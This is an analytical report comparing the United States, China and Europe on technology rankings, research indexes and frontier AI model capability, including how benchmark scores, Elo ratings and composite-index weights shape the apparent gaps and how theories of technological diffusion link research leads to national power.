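The number of technologies in which China leads rose from 57 to 66 in the December 2025 update, but eight of the nine gains were in technologies that ASPI had just added to its list, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) in The Strategist, ASPI's own commentary site. The 2026 update is easier to compare with the previous one because the list did not change. In that update, The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026) reports that China took the lead from the United States in natural language processing, genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy.

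The long record also shows that the United States was first in 60 of 64 technologies in the mid-2000s and lost nearly all of those leads within two decades, which is evidence against the idea that a research lead is hard to reverse.

Grouping the EU's members makes little difference to the overall result. As a bloc, the EU would be first in three of the 74 technologies, so China would still lead in at least 66. The EU was first in four in the previous update but has since lost its lead in small satellites. One of the four was geoengineering, where the United States ranked first among individual countries but the EU's members together published more high-impact research.

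A count of first places gives equal weight to narrow and wide leads, and to minor and vital technologies. It also depends on how finely ASPI divides each subject. The first edition had 12 technologies in advanced materials and manufacturing, where China is strong, and three in biotechnology. But China now leads in so many technologies that no reasonable regrouping would put another country first.

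The lower places are much less secure. According to ASPI, Britain was in the top five for 44 technologies in 2023 and 36 in 2024. It then rose to 48, partly because it placed in the top five for eight of the ten newly added technologies, and fell back to 40 in 2026. Consecutive updates share four of their five years of papers, so changes this large suggest that many countries are nearly level.

India now ranks second, ahead of the United States, in 16 of the technologies that China leads, and Iran has overtaken the United States in smart materials and biofuels. *Paper tiger?* reports very high ratios of home citations for both countries, so part of their rise may reflect researchers citing work from their own country. Iran's higher rank in smart materials probably does not mean that it makes better ones than the United States.

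ASPI's data on people show a different leader, the United States, which employs the largest share of researchers who write top papers. China and the EU are close together behind it. The data come from the career histories that researchers enter in ORCID, a public register. Registration is voluntary and many records are incomplete, so this comparison could understate the share of any country whose researchers use ORCID less.

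### Who pays for the tracker, and what it leaves out

The US State Department's Global Engagement Center and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation that promotes technological competitiveness, funded the first edition of ASPI's tracker, which drew on an earlier project funded by the Australian prime minister's department. Both American funders have an interest in evidence that China is a formidable rival, which is a good reason to be wary of ASPI's choice of technologies and its use of the word "monopoly". It is a weaker reason to doubt China's lead in papers, since Japan's science-policy institute and the Nature Index also find one.

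Gaida and colleagues warn that the tracker, which relies on research papers, does not measure manufacturing, how widely people use a technology, classified research, or whether a country is a "science and technology power". For example, China's research on aircraft engines was strong while its engines were reportedly unreliable. The 2026 update likewise describes the tracker as a measure of research effort, not of a country's current technological level.

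### How weights decide a ranking

A composite index can include money, products and much else besides papers, but someone must decide how much each indicator matters. The first step is to put the indicators on a common scale, because dollars and papers cannot be added. A common method gives the best country 100 and the worst 0:

scaled score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

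The analyst then multiplies each scaled score by a weight and adds up the results. Here are two imaginary countries, with the weights listed in the order of the indicators:

| | Papers | Investment | Products in use | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 60/20/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60.0 | 72.0 |
| Country B | 50 | 90 | 60 | 66.7 | 60.0 |

Country B wins with equal weights, but Country A wins if papers count for 60%. If the other two indicators share the remaining weight equally, Country A overtakes Country B when the weight on papers reaches about 43%. Anyone who knows the scores in advance can therefore choose the winner by choosing the weights, without changing the data.

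This reversal is possible only because each country is ahead on at least one indicator. If Country A were ahead on all three, no set of weights could put Country B first. Readers can therefore test a published ranking by checking whether the leader is ahead on every indicator or only on those with large weights.

The scale can matter as much as the weights. Suppose three countries invest $100 billion, $10 billion and $8 billion, and the lowest figure in the index is $1 billion. The formula gives them 100, 9 and 7 points. If the analyst takes logarithms first, which shrinks large differences, the scores become 100, 50 and 45, and the leader's margin over second place falls from 91 points to 50.

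### Harvard's index

Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center compare 25 countries in five sectors in the *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (2025). They assembled more than 3,375 data points, mostly from 2023, and estimated missing figures from variables such as GDP and population. To set the sector weights, they rated each sector from one to five on six criteria, including its geopolitical significance and military uses. Semiconductors received 35% of the total weight, AI 25%, biotechnology 20%, space 15% and quantum technology 5%.

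Each sector has its own indicators and weights. The AI score is made up as follows:

| Part of the AI score | Weight (%) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Economic resources | 20 | Private funding, plus state-guided funds for China |
| Human capital | 20 | AI publications |
| Algorithms | 15 | Notable machine-learning models |
| Computing power | 15 | Ranked supercomputers |
| Data | 15 | Internet users and broadband |
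| Accuracy of top models | 10 | Results in head-to-head tests |
| Global role | 2.5 | Part in summits and agreements |
| Regulation | 2.5 | AI-related laws passed |

Some of these measures are crude. For example, a country gains points for each AI law it passes, whatever the law does. Rosenbach and colleagues admit that publications are an imperfect proxy for talent and that a list of supercomputers misses much of the computing power AI developers use.

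The United States leads in every sector, most clearly in AI and space, but its lead over China in biotechnology is narrow. Europe's overall score is about half that of the United States and two-thirds that of China. Europe ranks third in AI, biotechnology and quantum technology, but also trails Russia in space and Japan, Taiwan and South Korea in semiconductors.

"Europe" here means France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. It includes two countries outside the EU and omits 22 of the EU's 27 members, among them Sweden and Ireland, so the score is only a rough guide to the EU's position. The Harvard researchers Rosenbach and Giannone, in *US, China and Europe*, describe Europe as an "interested observer" of a contest between the United States and China.

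Changing the sector weights would not alter the order of the three, because the United States is first in every sector and China is ahead of Europe in every sector. Changing the weights within sectors could alter it. In AI, China leads in human capital and data, which together make up 35% of the score, while the United States leads in the four parts that make up 60%. A large enough increase in the weight of publications and internet users would put China first in AI. China is well ahead in quantum sensing and communications, so giving those two fields more weight could put it first in quantum technology.

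Adding sectors could also change the result. Rosenbach and colleagues based their five sectors on a White House list of critical technologies. The index has no sector for advanced materials or for batteries, a field in which China produced 65% of the high-impact research in ASPI's first edition.

### Totals, rates and fixed pots

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, publishes a third measure, the Global Innovation Index. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026) ranks 139 economies, led by Switzerland, Sweden and the United States. South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Finland and Denmark come next, and China is tenth for the second year running, according to Yicai Global's *China Retains 10th Spot in WIPO Ranking of World’s Most Innovative Economies* (2026). The EU has no entry, but four of its members are in the top ten.

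Switzerland can rank above the United States because WIPO adjusts many of its roughly 80 indicators for the size of the economy or population. For example, it counts venture-capital deals per billion dollars of GDP. The index therefore measures how innovative a country is for its size and is a poor guide to the relative power of states.

Countries compare differently on science-based start-ups once population is taken into account. *中国位居2026全球创新指数第十* (金, 2026) reports WIPO figures of 12,752 start-ups in the United States, 3,466 in China and 2,133 in the United Kingdom. China is second in total, but has only two or three for every million people, compared with about 31 in the United Kingdom and 37 in the United States. WIPO's ranking of innovation clusters also depends on whether it is adjusted for size. Shenzhen, Hong Kong and Guangzhou together form the largest cluster, while the area around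 San Jose and San Francisco is among the most innovative for its size.

Small differences in score can separate the top places. *Switzerland remains the world's most innovative country* (2025), published by the Swiss government's SME Portal, reports 2025 scores of 66.0 for Switzerland, 62.6 for Sweden and 61.7 for the United States. A modest change in method might well put the United States ahead of Sweden.

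To test the index for this sort of sensitivity, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recalculated the 2025 rankings many times with different weights, estimates of missing data and ways of combining the main components. Every published rank fell within the range that contained 90% of the simulated ranks for that economy (Joint Research Centre, 2025). This shows that the ranking does not depend on an unusual choice of weights by WIPO, but individual ranks remain inexact because a range can cover several places. The simulations also kept the same indicators and the same adjustments for size, and a ranking by totals would look quite different.

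In *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025) also found some indicators that fit badly with the rest. Growth in labour productivity had almost no statistical influence on the results, which is awkward for an innovation index because higher productivity is one of the main benefits governments hope innovation will bring. A newly added indicator rewards countries for having young populations, although such countries generally score worse on the index as a whole.

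An earlier index, published in January 2021 by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, compared only these three powers. It gave the United States 44.6 points for AI, China 32 and the European Union 23.3. The scores add up to about 100 because the Center divided a fixed number of points among the three for each indicator. One side can therefore gain points only if another loses them, even when all three are improving. A side with half as many points as a rival also does not necessarily have half its capability.

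The American lead in that index depended partly on how its categories were weighted, since China was ahead in data and in the adoption of AI. China ranked second overall, but when the Center adjusted for the number of workers, the EU moved ahead of it and the United States stayed first.

### Why ASPI and Harvard name different leaders

ASPI counts papers, while Harvard also counts money, companies and working technology. Ethan Kessler, who co-wrote the Harvard index, said that in space, for example, the United States is far ahead in successful launches, which the index includes, but countries are closer together in publications, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. still ahead of China in tech race*. Kessler also pointed to America's deep capital markets and good conditions for new businesses.

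Harvard's ranking uses ASPI's publication data in its scores for AI, biotechnology and semiconductors, so the total that puts the United States first already includes China's lead in papers. Publications make up a fifth of the AI score, and American strengths in funding, computing and models outweigh China's lead.

Timing cannot explain the disagreement between Harvard and ASPI. China was gaining ground, and Harvard's data, mostly from 2023, are older than the papers from 2021 to 2025 in ASPI's latest count. But ASPI already ranked China first in 37 of 44 technologies in its edition based on papers from 2018 to 2022.

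Harvard's index is better for judging what countries can build and operate now, because its indicators include launches, factories and market shares. But it counts spending as strength. If two countries train equally good AI models and one does so at a tenth of the cost, the cheaper programme earns fewer points for economic resources, although most people would consider it the greater achievement. ASPI's tracker avoids that problem and shows earlier where research effort is going, but it cannot show whether the effort produces anything that works.

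SCSP's *Standardized Framework* keeps such differences visible by rating the United States and China from one to five on each of five dimensions of a technology and plotting the ratings side by side on a chart. The ratings still involve judgement, but readers can see when one country leads in research and the other in deployment without having to accept a weighting of the two.

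## Who leads in AI, and how the gap is measured

In spring 2026, estimates of how far Chinese AI models were behind American ones ranged from almost nothing to about eight months. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, put the performance gap at 2.7% and called it "effectively closed". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek about eight months behind.

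The 2.7% figure itself means very little. The findings also conflict less than they seem to, because Stanford HAI reported which answers people prefer, while Epoch and CAISI measured which tasks models can do.

### What the 2.7% means

The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI divided the 39-point difference by the lower rating to get 2.7%.

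The trouble is that the zero of such a scale is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius, where 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. The standard Elo formula from chess converts a difference of *d* points into the share of comparisons that the higher-rated model should win:

share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. This report calculated that figure; it is not Stanford HAI's. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the percentage gap would fall to 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would rise to 8.4%, although the models, the votes and the 56% would stay the same.

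The last column below applies the formula to other pairs of ratings that Stanford HAI reports:

| Higher-rated model | Lower-rated model | Difference (points) | Gap as a percentage | Expected share of wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 0.4 | 51 |
| Anthropic's best, March 2026 | OpenAI's best | 22 | 1.5 | 53 |
| Anthropic's best, March 2026 | China's best (ByteDance) | 39 | 2.7 | 56 |
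| Anthropic's best, March 2026 | Best from Mistral, of France | 87 | 6.1 | 62 |

A 56% share of wins supports a modest version of Stanford HAI's conclusion, that people who ask a chatbot ordinary questions will barely notice which country it comes from. But it is poor evidence of how the models compare on difficult work, because voters can only choose by style when both models answer correctly, and few voters could check a long proof or a complicated program.

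Companies can also improve their ratings without improving their models much. Stanford HAI cites research showing that developers can try several variants of a model and that training on Arena-style data raises scores on Arena-style tests. It is unclear whether this favours American or Chinese companies.

Quartz misreported the percentage as a lead of "2.7 percentage points", which wrongly implies that the two models took the same exam. Quartz also noted that Google and OpenAI support the AI Index and that some of its authors work at AI companies.

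### How Epoch turns test scores into months

Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for AI models. A simple average would not work, because developers rarely run every model on every benchmark and old benchmarks become too easy. Epoch uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who answered different questions. The analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each model gets one number for its capability. Each benchmark gets one number for its difficulty and another, the slope, for how sharply scores on it rise with capability:

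expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the difficulty is 140 and the slope 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73%. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, scores 150. Its zero point is as arbitrary as Arena's, but Epoch avoids the problem by expressing the gap in months.

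There are two ways to convert a model's score into a lag in months. The first is to find when an American model first reached the same score. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind. The second is to divide the difference in scores by the rate of progress. The best American model in April, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.35, which is 7.75 points more than K2.6. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gap of 7.75 points equals nearly seven months.

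So the same model was five or seven months behind on the same scale. The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's range for K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, is equivalent to about nine months of progress. An average over several years is more reliable than the figure for any one model, but the gaps in Epoch's average have ranged from four to 14 months.

The gap in capability can grow even when the lag in months stays constant. If models improve by 6 points a year, the rate Epoch finds for those that do not reason step by step, a seven-month lag equals 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, it equals about 8. If American progress speeds up further, China will have to improve faster to stay seven months behind.

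Most benchmarks are public, so a model may have been trained on the questions or many similar ones. This would make a company that prepares for the tests look closer to the frontier than it is. Using a single capability score also means assuming that a model good at one task is good at the others, although a model may be excellent at programming and mediocre at mathematics.

### How the US government tests Chinese models

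The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simpler version of the same theory, without the slopes. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, on rented cloud computers, which it could do because V4 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it. It then compared the model with American ones in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, weighting each field equally.

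On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. This gap is far larger than the 56% on Arena, although CAISI and Arena use the same type of rating scale.

The gap is concentrated in certain tests:

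| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 81 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 46 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 32 |

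The results DeepSeek reported put V4 level with American models about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4's weak results on the puzzles and PortBench may be partly because those tests are not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on them. Difficulty probably matters as much as secrecy, because the gap is even wider on CAISI's hacking test, which is public, and the first three tests have become too easy to separate good models from the best ones.

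In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a lag of six months, down from eight. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months before it. However, the published results no longer include the abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek had done badly, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of tests.

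CAISI has an interest in the outcome. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts "to secure and advance American leadership in AI". CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps the questions secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they favor American models. When it assessed GLM-5.2, CAISI also tested the leading American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers have to use those models with the safeguards on, so the gap in hacking ability may be smaller in practice than CAISI measured.

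There are also good reasons to take the results seriously. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the scores, and it reproduced some of the companies' own results to check that it was running their models properly. It also reported findings awkward for Washington. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out, and DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Epoch, which is American but not part of the government, reached a similar estimate using a different set of benchmarks.

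### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

Twice in eighteen months, a Chinese model convinced many people that China had closed the gap with the United States. The first was DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it to reason by having it produce groups of answers and scoring them against fixed rules, without the human-labelled examples or separate judging model that other methods need. R1 performed so well for its cost that American technology shares briefly lost more than a trillion dollars in value. By February it was five points behind the best American model on Arena.

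The American companies then pulled ahead again. In November 2025 CAISI (2025) called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but found that it was still behind the leading American models. On Epoch's scale Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 145, five points less than GPT-5, which was released three months earlier.

The second was Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that K3 had reset the AI race overnight. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up in frontier AI.

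How far K3 was behind depends almost entirely on the test:

| Test | Kimi K3's result | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, building web pages | 1st | None |
| Artificial Analysis index | 3rd | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch's scale, unofficial estimate | 155.5 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 months |

K3's lead in the first row was narrow. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives ratings of 1,679 for K3 and 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so by the Elo formula people should prefer K3's web pages to Claude's about 57% of the time. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. In hacking, tests by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute placed K3 above GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American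 models.

The index in the second row comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The way the index is weighted explains much of K3's high rank. According to scaling01, short programming problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58% of the total. That weighting suits a business deciding what to buy. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) also ranked the model second to Fable 5 at office work such as preparing spreadsheets. But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, although Axios had reported that it was 40% cheaper.

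Moonshot's own comparisons were selective too. Two-thirds of the 35 benchmarks it published tested vision or work as an agent, and hardly any tested advanced mathematics. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

Epoch's scale is the best of these guides to general ability because it covers more kinds of task and accounts for their difficulty. Its estimate for K3 is 155.5, with a range of about 154 to 158. The low end is close to GPT-5.2, released seven months before K3, and the high end is close to GPT-5.5, released three months before. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi noted that the estimate lay exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If so, K3 continued the steady progress of earlier Chinese models.

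All these comparisons use models that companies have released or announced, and the most capable models may be neither. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview from February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and more than three months before Fable 5 went on sale. From Anthropic's figures, scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch's scale. At the pace of Chinese progress up to July, Chinese models would reach that score around March 2027, or at the end of 2026 if the fastest companies kept up their pace. That would be a lag of nine to eleven months from the announcement, compared with about five months when measured back from K3. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, and nobody outside the companies knows how good those are.

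Some of China's speed may depend on American progress. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The extent is unknown. A company that learns from a rival's models can follow closely at low cost but may find it hard to overtake, since it would then have no stronger model to learn from. Since 2023, Chinese models have come within four months of the frontier but have never led it on Epoch's scale. Distillation could explain this pattern, but so could a shortage of chips.

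In December 2026 the strongest public models were still American, and the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind.

### Models, money, chips and people

Counts of models, money, patents and people show what each side has to work with. Stanford HAI collected most of these figures, and some of them contradict one another as much as the estimates of performance do:

| Measure | Year | United States | China | Europe |
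|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models | 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| Private investment ($ billion) | 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 20.9 |
| Data centres of all kinds | 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | Germany 529, UK 523 |
| AI patents granted (% of world) | 2024 | 12.1 | 74.2 | 3.0 |
| Citations to AI patents (% of world) | 2010–2024 | 51.9 | 29.8 | 4.2 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited in AI | 2024 | 46 | 41 | UK 9, Germany 8 |
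| AI authors and inventors | 2025 | 220,520 | Not covered | Germany 48,520, UK 34,370 |

Epoch's staff choose the notable models by hand, looking for technical advances, historical importance or many citations. The count therefore depends on their judgement, and a minor model counts as much as a major one. One of Europe's two models was French and the other British, so the EU had one. A model's nationality can also be unclear. Google DeepMind is based in London, and one of Epoch's tables lists its models as both American and British, while a later one lists them as American.

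The United States had 23 times as much private AI investment as China in 2025. Stanford HAI warns that this comparison leaves out Chinese government guidance funds, which invest state money both for profit and to serve official priorities, and which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Even if the funds had spent all of that in 2025, the United States would still have led. A longer period gives a fairer comparison. From 2013 to 2025, private AI investment came to $757 billion in the United States and $132 billion in China, a ratio of nearly six to one. Adding the $184 billion to the Chinese total lowers the ratio to about 2.4 to one.

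The figures also leave out what large companies spend from their own revenue, such as Google's capital expenditure of more than $150 billion in 2025. Europe attracted more private investment than China, even without Britain's $5.9 billion, but only $3.2 billion of it went to generative AI, which produces text and images. American companies in that field received $164 billion. European governments have done little to make up the difference. Stanford HAI found about $3.7 billion of public AI contracts in Europe from 2013 to 2024, nearly half of them British, compared with $20.4 billion of contracts and grants in the United States.

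Computing capacity may be the most important of these measures for training frontier models, but it is one of the hardest to divide among countries. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had a combined capacity equal to 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the total has been growing 3.3-fold each year. Nvidia designed over 60% of this capacity, Google and Amazon most of the rest, and Huawei a small but growing share. These shares don't show where the chips are. They also don't show who can make them, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the leading ones. Data centre counts do show location, but they count a small server building the same as a giant AI campus.

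The evidence points to a large American advantage in computing power. American data centres use the most electricity, followed by China's and then Europe's. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2 Thinking, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. American export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to the best chips, but their models are closer to the frontier than their computing power would suggest.

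China has more AI patents than the United States, but American ones are more likely to be cited. Only 19% of American AI patents have never been cited by a later one, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. Home bias affects patent citations too, and some economists doubt that citations measure a patent's importance at all. The two countries are now close in highly cited research. The United States produced 64 of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China's count rose from 33 to 41. These papers have become a less useful guide to frontier models, because companies produce over 90% of notable models but wrote only six of the top 100 papers in 2024, down from 17 in 2021.

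Nobody has a good count of who uses open-weight models, the area where China's position is strongest. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, American developers' share of downloads has fallen since 2023, and the lost share has gone largely to models uploaded by users with no declared affiliation. Many of those users upload adapted copies of other people's models, so it is often impossible to tell which country a model originally came from. Downloads are also a loose measure of use, because one company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. Europe does better in open-source software. It has 24% of the AI projects that attract at least modest interest on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 32% for the United States and 11% for China, though many Chinese developers use domestic sites instead.

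Europe is strongest in AI talent. The data company Zeki counts about 120,000 AI authors and inventors in the eight EU countries it lists, more than half the American number, and Switzerland has more per head than any other country in the count. Zeki's figures do not cover China, so they cannot show whether the United States leads the world. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. Europe's lack of frontier models therefore stems more from a shortage of money and computing power than from a shortage of researchers.

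## Whether a research lead becomes economic and military power

Governments care about rankings of research and AI models largely because they expect the leader to become richer and stronger. The best-known theory behind that expectation concerns "leading sectors", new industries that grow much faster than the rest of the economy. It holds that the first country to dominate such an industry gains an economic lead and then a military one. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues instead that great powers rise by spreading a new technology through their whole economy, whoever invented it.

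### From a new industry to a navy

*Leading Sectors and World Powers*, by the political scientists Modelski and Thompson, links surges of innovation to major wars and changes in world leadership. Thompson (2012) describes the sequence in *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications*. One country, the "lead economy", has a near monopoly on a cluster of radical inventions and earns exceptional profits from them. This unsettles its rivals, and a long war among the leading powers follows. The lead economy can spend its surplus on building a winning coalition and on forces with worldwide reach, at first navies and later also air and space power. It emerges less exhausted than the others and has a second wave of innovation, until its rivals learn its techniques and catch up.

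The standard cases are Britain and the United States. Britain led in cotton and iron, then in steam and railways. The United States led in steel, chemicals and electrical goods, then in cars, aircraft and electronics. Thompson traces the pattern back through Dutch trade and Portuguese pepper to 10th-century China. The historian Paul Kennedy popularised the general view in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, according to a review published by the IMF (2024).

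The economic half of the theory has some statistical support. Thompson and a co-author found that growth in the leader's new industries drives growth in its whole economy, and that growth elsewhere then erodes its lead. The military half rests on only five "global wars" since 1494. The theory is also hard to refute, because scholars can choose the leading sectors after they know which country became dominant. Thompson doubts that the pattern will last. In a later essay, *Revising a Long-term Perspective on Kondratieff Phenomena*, he suggests that new technologies may in future come from several countries at once, with no single lead economy.

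Ding accepts that wealth can become military strength. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he calls economic power the "most fungible" kind, meaning the easiest to convert into others. But the conversion can be slow, and a government may choose not to make it. The American economy overtook Britain's in the late 19th century, yet the United States kept only a small peacetime army until 1940. Japan grew rich after 1945 but relied on the United States for much of its defence. The Soviet Union, by contrast, matched American nuclear forces for decades with a much smaller economy, though this caused its people great hardship.

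### Ding's diffusion theory

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding concentrates on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and work well with other inventions. The main gains arrive decades after the invention, once ordinary companies have learned to use it. An early monopoly therefore matters less than what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that produce many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

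A technology that modestly improves many industries can add more to national growth than a single fast-growing new industry. In a hypothetical economy, a new industry that makes up 3% of the economy and whose productivity grows by 10% a year adds about 0.3 percentage points to national growth. A technology that raises productivity growth by one percentage point in industries making up 60% of the economy adds 0.6 points.

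Ding tests the theory on three historical periods:

| Period | Industry that should have decided the outcome | Country that came out ahead | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Cotton textiles, led by Britain | Britain | Mechanics and engineers spread machinery across many industries |
| Second Industrial Revolution | Chemicals, led by Germany | United States | Machine tools and interchangeable parts spread across manufacturing |
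| Computer age | Consumer electronics, led by Japan | United States | Computers spread further, with help from a large supply of software engineers |

Britain was ahead in both invention and use, so its case is not evidence for one theory over the other. It does show how skills spread. Mechanics' institutes, for example, held evening lectures for working people.

Germany is a more revealing case because it had the better scientists and the dominant chemical industry, yet the United States became the leading economy. Today's paper counts raise a similar question, and Germany's experience is discouraging for any country that relies on them. However, in his list of leading sectors, Thompson credits the United States with chemicals, steel and electrical goods. If he is right, the American rise also fits his theory. Germany's case counts against that theory only if one accepts Ding's choice of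 industry.

Japan is the clearest example of a predicted change of leadership that never happened. Its companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers raised productivity far more in the United States than in Japan, including in services, and American growth picked up in the 1990s. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarises Ding as arguing that Japan could innovate but could not capitalise on what it had achieved.

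Ding also tested the link between software-engineering education and computer use across a larger group of countries. This helps support the claim that skills promote diffusion, but the claim that diffusion increases national power still rests on the historical cases.

### Did Japan ever have a chance?

Five scholars discussed the book in a journal roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). One of them, David Kang, argues that Japan was too small to catch up with the United States. He puts its population in the 1990s at about a third of America's, though it was nearly half. Even so, Japan would have needed more than twice the American output per person to match total US output. China has four times as many people as the United States and could match its economy with a quarter of the output per person. Kang also blames Japanese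 governments for putting off economic reform for a generation.

Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan posed a real challenge to the United States. In the early 1990s, Japan's GDP per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total GDP reached 71%. China's total GDP is now only about 65% of the American level.

These figures mix two ways of converting currencies. With 47% of America's population and 85% of its GDP per person, Japan would have had a GDP about 40% the size of America's, so the 71% must come from market exchange rates at a time when the yen was very strong. At purchasing power parity, China's economy is roughly 30% larger than America's. Kang is therefore right that China is a much bigger challenger than Japan was. Ding's point about efficiency still holds, because China's GDP per person is less than a third of America's by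 either conversion.

Daniel Drezner makes the more general objection that analysts can usually recognise a general-purpose technology only after it has spread, so the theory explains the past better than it guides policy. Ding answers that researchers can look for early signs, such as how many different classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. The patent measure is a reasonable start, but it reflects where inventors think a technology might be useful, and they can be wrong.

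Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen similarly object that Ding judges a country's training institutions by whether diffusion followed. This is close to circular, because almost any education system looks effective in a country that did well. Ding concedes that the book does not specify which institutions work best, since they have ranged from evening lectures to computer science degrees.

Drezner also calls the book "devoid of politics" because it does not explain why some governments support diffusion and others do not. Ding suggests that decentralised systems may respond faster to changing demands for skills. Drezner's *State structure, technological leadership and the maintenance of hegemony* (2001) made a similar argument about invention, that a centralised state makes more mistakes and its regions cannot correct them. China's progress since then counts against that argument, although Chinese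 provinces and cities have a good deal of freedom to experiment.

### What patents add

Patents are closer to products than papers are, and Chinese inventors receive most of them. The National Science Board's *Translation to Impact* (2026) counts each invention once, when any patent office first grants it a patent. An invention patented only in China therefore counts as much as one also patented abroad.

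| Field | Patents worldwide, 2024 | China's share (%) | American patents in the top 1% by citations (%), 2010 | Same, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 110,000 | 75 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Biotechnology and medical technology | 89,000 | 64 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Quantum technology | 7,500 | 57 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
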